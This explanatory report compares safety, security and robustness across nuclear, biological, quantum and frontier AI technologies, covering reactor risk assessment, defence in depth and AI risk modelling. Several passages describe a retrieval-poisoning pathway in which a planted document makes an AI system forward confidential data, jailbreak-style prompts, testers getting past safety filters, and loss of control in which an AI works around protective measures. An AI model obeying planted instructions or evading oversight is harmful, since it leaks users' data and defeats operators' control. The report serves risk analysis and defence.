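# Safety, security and robustness across quantum, nuclear, biological and AI technologies

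## The four technologies and what safety, security and robustness mean in each

Nuclear technology, laboratory biology, quantum computing and artificial intelligence (AI) all offer large benefits and carry some chance of very large harm. Nuclear engineers and biologists have worked for decades on routines to prevent accidents, theft and misuse, and cryptographers are now replacing the encryption that a future quantum computer could break. People who design rules for advanced AI borrow from these older fields, especially nuclear technology. How well this works depends partly on facts about each technology and partly on vocabulary, because "safety" and "security" mean slightly different things to reactor engineers, virologists and machine-learning researchers.

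### The technologies and the harm people fear from them

Nuclear technology releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, mainly uranium and plutonium. A power reactor does this steadily to make heat and then electricity, while a bomb does it almost at once. People fear that a reactor accident will spread radioactive material over the surrounding country, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. They also fear that nuclear weapons will be used in war, or spread to more governments or to terrorists. Civilian nuclear power grew partly out of weapons work. That overlap was the main reason governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, as two of its advisory groups recount in *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*. The agency inspects nuclear material and sets safety standards.

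Laboratory biologists grow, study and alter microbes, often to diagnose disease or develop vaccines. Synthetic biology extends this to designing genetic sequences and whole organisms. *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025) reports that it helped vaccine makers produce a COVID-19 candidate 66 days after the virus's genome was published. A worker could catch an infection in the laboratory and carry it home, or someone could deliberately steal a pathogen or engineer a worse one. Deliberate attacks are rare, but the anthrax attacks of October 2001 led the United States to tighten its rules on dangerous agents. Vestergaard also notes that both states and non-state groups have built arsenals of deadly diseases.

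A quantum computer works with qubits, physical systems that follow the laws of quantum mechanics, and for certain mathematical problems it could take shortcuts that ordinary computers can't. One of these shortcuts could break widely used encryption. Farkas (2026) explains in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* that the widely used RSA system multiplies two large prime numbers to produce a public number of up to 617 digits. Multiplying the primes is easy, but today's computers can't recover them from a product that large. A quantum computer could do so with a method called Shor's algorithm.

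Nobody has a machine that can run Shor's algorithm at that scale. The largest devices listed in *Quantum Horizon* (2026) have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, but hundreds of thousands to millions are needed, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, warns that attackers can already copy encrypted data and wait for a machine that can decrypt it. Such a machine would also let them forge the signatures that phones use to recognise genuine software updates. Membrey, whose employer sells a service with quantum-resistant encryption, cites a survey in which experts' average estimate of the chance of such a machine within ten years was between 28% and 49%.

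Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes systems that write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help users plan tasks with many steps. Misuse would be someone applying those abilities to a cyberattack or to work on a pathogen. Malfunction would be a model failing in an unfamiliar situation when an army or a hospital relies on it. Some people also fear loss of control, in which a highly autonomous system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. The Federation finds disagreement about how seriously to take that fear. Some people regard the current discussion as overhyped, others expect a powerful but manageable technology, and others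 expect systems that humans may fail to constrain.

### How each field divides the words

Safety is protection against unintended harm, and security is protection against deliberate harm, such as theft, sabotage or misuse. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly under faults, unusual conditions or attack, so it supports both safety and security. For example, the containment building around a nuclear reactor holds in radioactive material after an accident and shields the reactor from an assault.

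Even in the nuclear field, where the terms are carefully defined, safety and security overlap. In its glossary, the IAEA defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts. The IAEA acknowledges that there is no exact distinction between the two, since safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause". On that reading, a radioactive release after sabotage is a matter of both safety and security.

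The difference between safety and security is clearer in what a plant has to withstand. For safety, the operator works out a design basis accident, which the regulator reviews, and must show that the accident would have no unacceptable radiological impact. For security, the government defines a design basis threat, which specifies the number of attackers, their weapons and explosives, and what help they have from insiders. The government does this because it has intelligence that operators lack. Unlike earthquakes and burst pipes, attackers also look for ways around the plant's protection.

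Nuclear specialists use "safeguards" in a narrower sense than ordinary English does. For the IAEA, safeguards are the checks by which inspectors verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, so the concern is diversion by a government rather than theft. The US nuclear regulator uses the word more broadly, and its glossary entry *Safeguards* also covers domestic accounting, guards and physical protection.

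Biologists speak of biosafety and biosecurity. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines biosafety as the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release. Biosecurity covers the control of biological material and related equipment, skills and data to prevent unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse or release. The guidance explicitly includes accidental cases, so biosecurity is not limited to intentional harm. According to the University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual*, some countries say "biosecurity" where others say "biosafety", and biosafety levels, the four grades of laboratory precaution, already contain several security measures. This vocabulary has no separate term for robustness. The closest equivalent is containment that still holds when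 a fan breaks or a worker makes a mistake.

A quantum computer poses no danger to people nearby comparable to a reactor's, so safety hardly comes up. Robustness is the central engineering problem, because qubits make errors constantly. Builders use error correction to combine many unreliable physical qubits into one dependable "logical" qubit, and a fault-tolerant computer keeps calculating correctly despite the errors. Cryptographic security concerns whether the encryption in other people's systems, such as banks, hospitals and phones, would hold against such a machine. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* reports that a thousand to a few thousand logical qubits would be enough to break RSA and its common alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography. Progress on robustness therefore endangers the security of those systems. More reliable AI models carry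 some of the same risk, because they are also more reliable tools for attackers, but sturdier reactors do not.

AI researchers usually discuss accidents and misuse, which roughly correspond to safety and security. They also discuss adversarial robustness, which means that a model keeps behaving as intended when someone designs inputs to make it fail, such as a prompt written to make a chatbot comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

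Loss of control fits this scheme badly. It is a safety problem in that no human intends the harm, but the system might work around protective measures as a security adversary would. The Federation of American Scientists reaches a similar conclusion from a standard national-security formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. With very autonomous systems, threat and vulnerability may be hard to separate, since a weakness in oversight could turn the AI system into the threat. A developer that takes this seriously needs something like a design basis threat for its own product, and it isn't clear who could write one.

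### When one aim gets in the way of another

Nuclear plants install barriers to slow down intruders, but in an emergency the same barriers slow down staff trying to get out and people trying to get in to deal with the fault. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Group described this conflict between security and safety in 2010. It also described a case in which guards take up positions where equipment the plant needs for safety is in their field of fire. The group's remedy is to make one management structure at the site responsible for both safety and security.

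Safety and security also conflict in laboratories, though less severely. Good biosafety practice is to label the door with the name of the agent inside, which helps firefighters but also thieves. UNC advises putting the health of staff and the surrounding environment before biosecurity where no law requires a biosecurity programme.

Safety and security also conflict, more widely, over sharing information. Nuclear safety staff want to share accounts of incidents so that other plants can avoid similar ones, while security staff want to limit knowledge of weaknesses to a few people. AI developers who find a flaw in their own safeguards face the same choice, and they can't settle it by classifying the flaw as a safety or security matter.

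### What the technologies have in common

All four technologies are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. The work needed to get from one use to the other varies a lot. Ordinary reactor fuel needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb. By contrast, Vestergaard describes an experiment in which researchers repurposed MegaSyn, an AI tool for drug discovery, to identify 40,000 toxic molecules, including nerve agents, in under six hours. This design step took almost no extra effort, though making and using such a substance is much harder.

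The worst outcomes are also rare or have never happened, which leaves little experience to learn from. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, bases the comparison between AI and nuclear technology on the risk of irreversible, possibly catastrophic failure that both carry, despite their different physics. Quantum computing differs because its feared harm is a broad loss of confidentiality and trust, which would be serious for a state or a bank but would not directly kill people.

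Rivalry between states makes it harder for them to be cautious. Kobie (2026) reports in *EU bets €50 billion on quantum sovereignty* that the European Union is committing that sum to quantum "sovereignty". Commentators often compare AI competition to the nuclear arms race, but Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that scholars mostly reject the "arms race" label for AI as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy and is not a particular weapon. The competitive pressure exists whether or not the label fits. Hatz describes a model of technology races, by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

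Secret knowledge can also leak. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, despite its secrecy. Toby Ord, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, concludes that AI developers shouldn't count on secrecy to buy time for last-minute safety work. In biology, the WHO guidance covers information as well as microbes, and Health Policy Watch's headline, *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments*, shows how far concern now extends beyond professional laboratories. Someone who steals a reactor design still needs rare material and a large plant to use it, whereas stolen model weights, as Makrehchi stresses, spread easily.

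| Technology | Physical form | Main developers | Ease of copying | How well people understand failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Large plants; rare, radioactive material | States and licensed companies | Hard: needs the material and the plant | Well for reactor accidents, less well for attacks |
| Laboratory biology | Living microbes, genetic data, common equipment | Universities, public institutes, drug and biotechnology firms | Microbes copy themselves; laboratory skill does not | Fairly well for known pathogens, poorly for engineered ones |
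| Quantum computing | Delicate specialised machines | Technology firms such as IBM and Google, with universities | Hard for machines, easy for published algorithms | Well for qubit errors, poorly for when code-breaking becomes possible |
| Frontier AI | Weight files that run on specialised chips | Mostly private companies | Trivial once someone has the weights; costly to train from scratch | Poorly: developers can't fully explain a model's behaviour |

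AI is closest to biology in how easily a finished product can be reproduced, and somewhat like nuclear technology in its need for scarce hardware. It does not match any other row in every column.

### What it means to draw a lesson

Hatz's review covers 43 works that use nuclear history or institutions to advise on AI. Their topics are the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of such comparisons say the two domains are too different. They argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of device, whereas AI is general-purpose software that is hard to detect and largely privately controlled, and there has been no event like Hiroshima to create agreement about its danger.

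Hatz replies that much of this literature doesn't need the domains to be alike. Some authors do look for a *template* to copy, such as the nuclear regulation principle that a developer must demonstrate in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit. Others look for a *warning*, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. This 1946 American proposal would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as a way to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that freezes one country's lead would probably be rejected for the same reason.

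Writers on AI also borrow vocabulary from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by being able to sabotage it. Nuclear history can also widen the range of policies that seem possible. Heads of government once heard serious proposals to give up national control of atomic energy, so similar ideas for AI can at least be discussed.

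This defence of the analogy is persuasive for warnings and vocabulary, but much less so for templates, which do require a likeness and are what legislators most often want. Hatz included only works that set out to derive insights for AI from the nuclear domain, and left out those without recommendations. The review therefore shows how people use the comparison, but not how often it misleads them. Some of the reviewed scholars admit that nuclear history is a single case that can't be rerun. Biology and quantum technology add a few more cases, which helps a little.

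A useful test of whether a practice from another field can serve as a template for AI is whether AI meets the conditions the practice depends on in its original field. Nuclear accounting, for example, works because the material can be weighed and doesn't multiply, so the IAEA can place any amount of unirradiated plutonium above 2 kilograms in its top category for protection. Microbes replicate, so an exact count may be impractical, and UNC suggests that a laboratory make a named person accountable for the material instead. Model weights are even harder to account for, because a thief can take a perfect copy and leave the original in place. Chips seem easier to count because they are solid objects, although Hatz notes that they give off no radiation and so are harder to detect than uranium.

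The first half of the test matters even before AI is considered, because a faithful copy of a practice that lacks what it needs in its original field will have the same weakness. For example, many proposals for an international AI agency are modeled on the IAEA, which has had trouble with enforcement in the nuclear field.

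## Estimating the chance of a severe accident

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for an operator to estimate their frequency by counting them. A plant can run for forty years without one and still be dangerous. Engineers therefore break an accident into steps that happen often enough to measure, such as power cuts and pump failures, and combine their probabilities. They call this probabilistic risk assessment, and several groups now want AI developers to do something similar.

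### From a power cut to a damaged core

A reactor core keeps producing heat long after shutdown, so the plant must keep cooling it, and most of the pumps need electricity. An assessor starts with an initiating event, which disturbs normal operation and requires the safety systems to respond. Suppose the plant loses its outside power supply 0.05 times a year, or once every twenty years. The assessor then draws an event tree, a diagram that runs forward in time and splits wherever a protection either works or fails. In this example, the backup diesel generators fail with probability 0.001. If they do, there is a 0.1 chance that staff don't restore power before the core overheats.

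| What happens after the plant loses outside power | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators run | 0.05 × 0.999 | about 0.05 |
| Generators fail, staff restore power in time | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 45 in a million |
| Generators fail, power comes back too late | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 5 in a million |

Only the last path damages the core. Its frequency of 5 in a million a year is an average of once in 200,000 years of running one reactor. The 0.1 is a conditional probability, the chance that staff are too late given that the generators have already failed. The condition matters because a storm that brings down the power lines may also block the roads needed to deliver a replacement generator.

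The 0.001 comes from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. If the plant has two generators and needs only one, it loses power only when both fail. The tree therefore joins the two failures with an AND gate, and the assessor multiplies their probabilities. A single generator fails if it doesn't start, its fuel pump breaks, or it overheats. Any one of these is enough, so the tree joins them with an OR gate, and the assessor adds their probabilities (and subtracts a tiny amount for double counting). If the three causes have probabilities of 0.02, 0.006 and 0.006, each generator has a 0.032 probability of failing, and the probability that both fail is 0.032 × 0.032, or about 0.001. The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently, which they don't in a common-cause failure, such as a flood that disables both.

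A full assessment repeats this for thousands of sequences and adds up the results to get the plant's core damage frequency. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first of three levels. At Level 2, analysts estimate the chance that the containment fails and radioactive material escapes, and at Level 3 they estimate the harm to people outside the plant. Analysts take their inputs from operating records, component tests and expert judgement.

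### The Reactor Safety Study and the safety goals

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first systematic study of the chance of a severe reactor accident. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) The team thought most melts would kill few people or none. According to the executive summary, which compared a hundred reactors with other hazards, a reactor accident that killed a thousand people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that did.

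Critics objected to the apparent precision of the estimates and to the comparison with a meteorite. In 1978 a review group appointed by the commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method and recommended using it more widely. But the group found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. It also judged that the executive summary described the report poorly. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

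Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had not analysed this plant, but they had rated small leaks and human error as larger contributors to risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. Touzet and colleagues recount that the older method, which analysed a few fixed accidents, had struggled to predict such a chain of equipment faults and mistakes, and that the probabilistic method spread quickly afterwards.

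In 1986 the commission adopted safety goals against which regulators could compare the estimates. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying suddenly in an accident or to their risk of dying of cancer. Nobody can measure additions that small, so the commission's staff instead use targets of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and less than 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. The sequence in the worked example would account for a twentieth of the core damage target. Advisers to the IAEA recommended core damage targets of 1 in 10,000 for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. The American figures are not licence conditions, so a plant that misses one doesn't automatically have to shut down.

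### Predictions against the record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five of them, excluding early and experimental designs, have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That rate, one per 4,000 reactor-years, is five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate and two and a half times the usual goal.

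How damning this is depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. The table gives the chance of at least three accidents, or at least five, in 20,000 reactor-years if accidents occur independently.

| Assumed true rate per reactor-year | Expected number | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 5% |

A true rate of 1 in 10,000 is quite believable if we count three accidents, but looks doubtful if we count five. Three is the fairer count for this test because it treats the three Fukushima reactors, all wrecked by a single tsunami, as one accident. Five is the right count for estimating how often cores melt.

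At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami then flooded the emergency generators and electrical switchgear. The tsunami was about twice as high as the one the operator had prepared for. It raised a failure probability that might be 0.001 on an ordinary day to close to 1. A risk assessment can be wrong even when all its arithmetic is right, because the assessor left out an initiating event or gave it far too low a frequency.

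The accident record doesn't prove that the estimate for any particular plant is wrong. Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike the two plants that Rasmussen's team studied, and operators changed their plants after each accident, so the past rate is a poor forecast. The record is also too short to confirm the very low rates that designers give for new reactors. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, fifteen times the total so far.

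The total is therefore the least reliable result, and the method's comparisons are more useful. For example, an engineer who learns that one valve is involved in half of the accident sequences can improve that valve without knowing the true total.

### Scenarios and estimates for AI

AI developers mostly test whether a model can do dangerous things, not how likely a severe accident is. They tighten precautions if the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability they set in advance. Touzet and colleagues object that a test score is only an input to a risk estimate. The score leaves out who would attack, which target they would choose and how they would reach it.

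They want developers both to build scenarios that trace every causal step from a hazard to a harm and to estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. Estimates made without scenarios tend to cover whatever is easy to measure, and decision-makers need the estimates to choose between scenarios. One of their event trees begins when a developer releases a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. It then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The method is the same as for the power cut, but no one has twenty years of records from which to estimate the probability of any branch.

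Touzet and colleagues also compare five industries and find that all of them combine probabilities with fixed requirements that a design must meet no matter how unlikely the event is. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. Banks rely mainly on probabilities, with stress tests as a backstop. Cybersecurity firms would also like to rely mainly on probabilities but lack data, since companies often conceal breaches and attackers don't publish their failures.

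The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, complicates the case for using the nuclear method in other fields. It doesn't accept probabilistic estimates for certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead provide measurements or test results, for example of hull strength at a given pressure. The Navy uses probabilities selectively, only for new technology such as lithium-ion batteries.

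For AI, Touzet and colleagues conclude that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove this. They concede that no one can currently do so, because developers train models on data without a blueprint of their internal logic. They call for more research on provably safe systems. Until that research succeeds, developers can offer only probability estimates, which Touzet and colleagues consider insufficient for such severe harms.

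### Bands instead of precise probabilities

A neural network has no pumps or valves whose failure rates an assessor could look up, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that replaces the parts list with four categories of "aspects". These are the system's capabilities; its domain knowledge, such as biology or hacking; its affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let it act; and the impact domains, meaning the parts of society or nature that could be harmed. The assessor takes each aspect in turn, imagines it at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and considers what harm becomes possible, whether because the system is good at something dangerous or because it performs a useful task badly.

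Assessors then describe each hazard as a pathway, a chain of events leading from the system to the harm. In one example, an AI system looks up answers in a store of documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the store. During a later, routine query, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to an outsider. Assessors trace such chains forward from the system, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm, as in a fault tree.

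For each pathway, the assessor chooses a severity level from 1 (marginal) to 6 (globally catastrophic) and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. Likelihood level 8 means odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and level 0 means odds longer than one to a trillion. A fixed table converts the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The assessor uses test results as evidence for single steps in a pathway. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor weighs how closely the test conditions resemble real use and records the reasoning. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately prefer rough estimates of many dangers to precise estimates of a few.

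The report card shows the highest risk level found in each group of aspects, so that averaging doesn't hide a grave scenario. A reactor assessor instead adds up the likelihoods of the accident sequences, because ten separate routes to the same disaster are about ten times as likely to produce it as one. On the report card, ten routes and one route can look identical, although an accompanying matrix lists how many scenarios fall into each combination of severity and likelihood. The procedure exists as a spreadsheet in an early test version, and the main text includes no assessment of a real AI system. It is not yet known whether two teams would give the same system similar scores.

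### What the EU Code requires

Some AI companies already have to model risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its section on severe risks covers providers of the most advanced models. Providers that sign must model each systemic risk they identify and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

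Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" modelling without defining it, and specialists don't agree on what the state of the art is (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). The Code also lets companies give their estimates in words, so it has no equivalent of the 1-in-10,000 goal for reactors. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is more specific about severity. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no yearly frequency that a developer must stay below.

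Practice among AI companies is uneven. One developer scored 50% for its published risk models in a grading exercise (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)).

That developer had published a model for biological and chemical weapons that covered a single pathway. It had not published one for loss of control, whose exact scenarios it called "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

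### A model that yields numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did produce figures. They model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, using a six-step method that they share with a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each attack they calculate:

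expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of its steps, such as getting into a network, running malicious code and moving between machines. Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding, as in the event tree.

The team first used past incidents and a specialist's review to set values for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. It then asked experts to estimate how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. This scenario required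 up to 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by having the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different specialists. The team then used Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from the stated ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Nuclear assessors also use this method.

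With the AI systems of October 2025, expected losses rose above the starting values in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. They rose further in a hypothetical case in which AI could solve the hardest selected task from each test. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools available then would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the drop is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates had, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average.

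Human and simulated experts also disagreed badly on the one scenario that both assessed. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these factors are multiplied, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. If two factors are each 70% lower, for example, their product is about eleven times lower. Nobody knows which group was nearer the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

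Estimates for biology are less complete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a similar formula, which calculates risk by multiplying yearly attacks, the chance of success and casualties, but it develops only the chance of success and gives no casualty estimate.

### Where the transfer breaks down

Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor design can fail, they have records of how often its parts fail, and the plant stays much the same for years. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, explain that people assessing AI systems have little of this.

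General-purpose AI models can fail, or help someone do harm, in more ways than anyone can list in advance. Any set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so the workshop's participants suggested that many current risk models give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help a developer decide which weakness to fix first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. The damage at Fukushima came from one initiating event that the operator had underrated, and someone assessing an AI system may be missing most of the possible initiating events.

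Data are also scarce, because the catastrophes in question haven't happened and organisations document few near misses. Better accident reporting could help. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a standard insurance model, which combines how often events occur with the size of the loss from each, but an analyst must specify the distribution of losses before calculating anything. Comparisons with a world without AI are also getting harder, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that investigators can't see. Researchers can still check single steps, for instance by giving novice hackers unrestricted access to a model, measuring how much better they do at a task, and comparing the result with the experts' estimate.

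Scarce data also make it hard to tell how the steps depend on one another. A model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if a model that manages one step always manages the rest. Asking experts for conditional probabilities, as Murray and colleagues do, deals with this in principle, but the experts have little evidence for judging the dependence. The number of pairs that might be linked also grows quickly, from ten with five factors to 45 with ten.

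Adversaries pose a different problem because they can learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign in which the first 100 failed attempts teach the attacker how to write the 101st, so a success rate based on past attempts understates the danger. Nuclear engineers largely avoid this problem. The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage, and governments set the design basis threat without first estimating how often such an attack will occur. Calculating the yearly frequency of AI-assisted attacks therefore uses the method in a way that nuclear engineers mostly do not.

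The models also change too fast for careful expert estimates to keep up. In May 2024 GPT-4o, then the best-known model, solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. By the autumn of 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. A careful round of expert estimates takes weeks or months, so it may describe a system that developers have already replaced. Workshop participants wanted assessors to update their risk models after events such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, but worried that the field lacks the staff to keep up. Simulating the experts with a language model is faster, but that model may share the blind spots of the models it is used to assess.

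Defenders of the method reply that people make these assumptions anyway whenever they release a model, and that making a structured estimate at least requires them to write the assumptions down. Jackson and colleagues think building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it shows where evidence is missing and which steps hold an attacker back. Murray and colleagues add that explicit numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two risk models with very different totals may still rank countermeasures in the same order, and a developer can act on that ranking.

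This reply justifies using the method to find weak points, which has also been its most successful use in reactors, but it doesn't justify releasing a model because someone has calculated that the yearly risk is below a limit. The Lewis group took much the same view of reactors in 1978, when it recommended the method but distrusted the overall risk estimates.

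## Independent layers of protection

Engineers protected reactors before they could estimate the chance of an accident, and they still don't rely on estimates alone. They put several layers of protection between the fuel and the public so that one failure does not lead to harm. This approach is called defence in depth, and its effectiveness depends on how independent the layers are.

### Five levels in a reactor

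*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, a 1996 report by an IAEA advisory group, divides protection into five levels, each of which takes over if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and bring it under control | Control and protection systems, monitoring |
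| 3 | Control the accidents the designers planned for | Emergency cooling and other safety systems |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | Extra equipment, accident management by staff |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant |

The levels exist to keep four physical barriers intact: the fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the cooling circuit and the containment building. The advisers put prevention first because a plant becomes less predictable once it leaves normal conditions. They also say that having several levels doesn't justify continuing to run the plant without one of them.

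Engineers strengthen a level with redundancy, which means installing more units than the job needs, such as two generators where one would do. They add diversity by using different kinds of equipment for the same job, so that a design fault in one kind doesn't disable the others. They also keep the units apart, for example in separate rooms with fireproof walls.

Designers must then show that the plant would survive a fixed list of accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. They must assume that a piece of safety equipment fails at the same moment, and they can't drop an accident from the list by calculating that it is very unlikely. The IAEA advisers recall, however, that engineers originally chose the accidents by their rough frequency. For a few events, such as the reactor vessel suddenly bursting, no independent layers are feasible, so engineers depend on good steel,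 wide margins and regular inspection.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

If each layer fails 1 time in 100, three independent layers all fail at once one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If 5% of each layer's failures come from a common cause that disables every layer, that cause alone defeats the whole system 5 times in 10,000 (0.05 × 0.01), which is 500 times as often.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
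|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 6 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 5 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 5 in 10,000 |

After the second layer, extra layers add almost no protection. Cutting the share of failures with a common cause from 5% to 1% would make the three-layer system five times safer, while adding a fourth layer would make it less than 1% safer. The same correction applies to the two backup generators in the earlier worked example. If 5% of their failures share a cause, the chance of losing both rises from 0.001 to about 0.0025, and the estimated frequency of core damage rises from 5 to about 13 in a million per year.

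Fukushima Daiichi had plenty of redundancy, with thirteen emergency diesel generators for six reactors, but the tsunami left only one working. The plant also had some diversity, because three of the generators were cooled by air and didn't need the seawater pumps that the wave wrecked. Two of those three stayed dry, but their switchgear was in a basement that flooded. The third was on higher ground with its switchgear intact, and staff used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 cool.

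The water also affected more than one level. It disabled the safety equipment of level 3 and then the lights and instruments that staff needed for level 4, while the earthquake and the wave damaged the roads and telephone lines that level 5 depended on. The IAEA advisers had warned fifteen years earlier that a flood or an earthquake could start an accident and at the same time disable the means of coping with it.

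After the accident, the IAEA revised its standard for reactor design, and several countries base their licensing rules on the revised version. Under this version, equipment should be independent, mainly between levels 3 and 4, according to IAEA training slides (2024). Many operators also bought portable pumps and generators. According to another set of IAEA slides, planning to cope with an accident does not justify leaving out permanent equipment where it is practicable.

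Small modular reactors contain less radioactive material than large plants, and some of their cooling systems work without pumps and tend to fail gradually. But several modules on one site may share a control room or a pool, so the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) suggests that they might be more prone to common-cause failure. If a regulator sets its limits assuming that only one module fails, a flood that disables four would have unacceptable consequences.

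### Error correction in quantum computers

Builders of quantum computers face the same arithmetic and can measure it far better. In the surface code, a leading design for error correction, the physical qubits behind one logical qubit form a square grid whose width is called the distance, *d*. At least (*d* + 1)/2 physical errors must coincide to fool the code. The logical error rate is therefore roughly

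ε = A × (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where *p* is the physical error rate, *p_th* is a threshold of around 1%, and *A* is a constant. Above the threshold a larger code makes things worse, because the extra qubits bring in more errors than the code can correct. Below it, every increase in distance divides the error rate again, which is exponential suppression. Suppose *p* is half the threshold. At distance 3 the exponent is 2 and the error rate is *A*/4. At distance 5 the exponent is 3 and the rate is *A*/8. That halving costs 32 more qubits, since the grid grows from 17 to 49.

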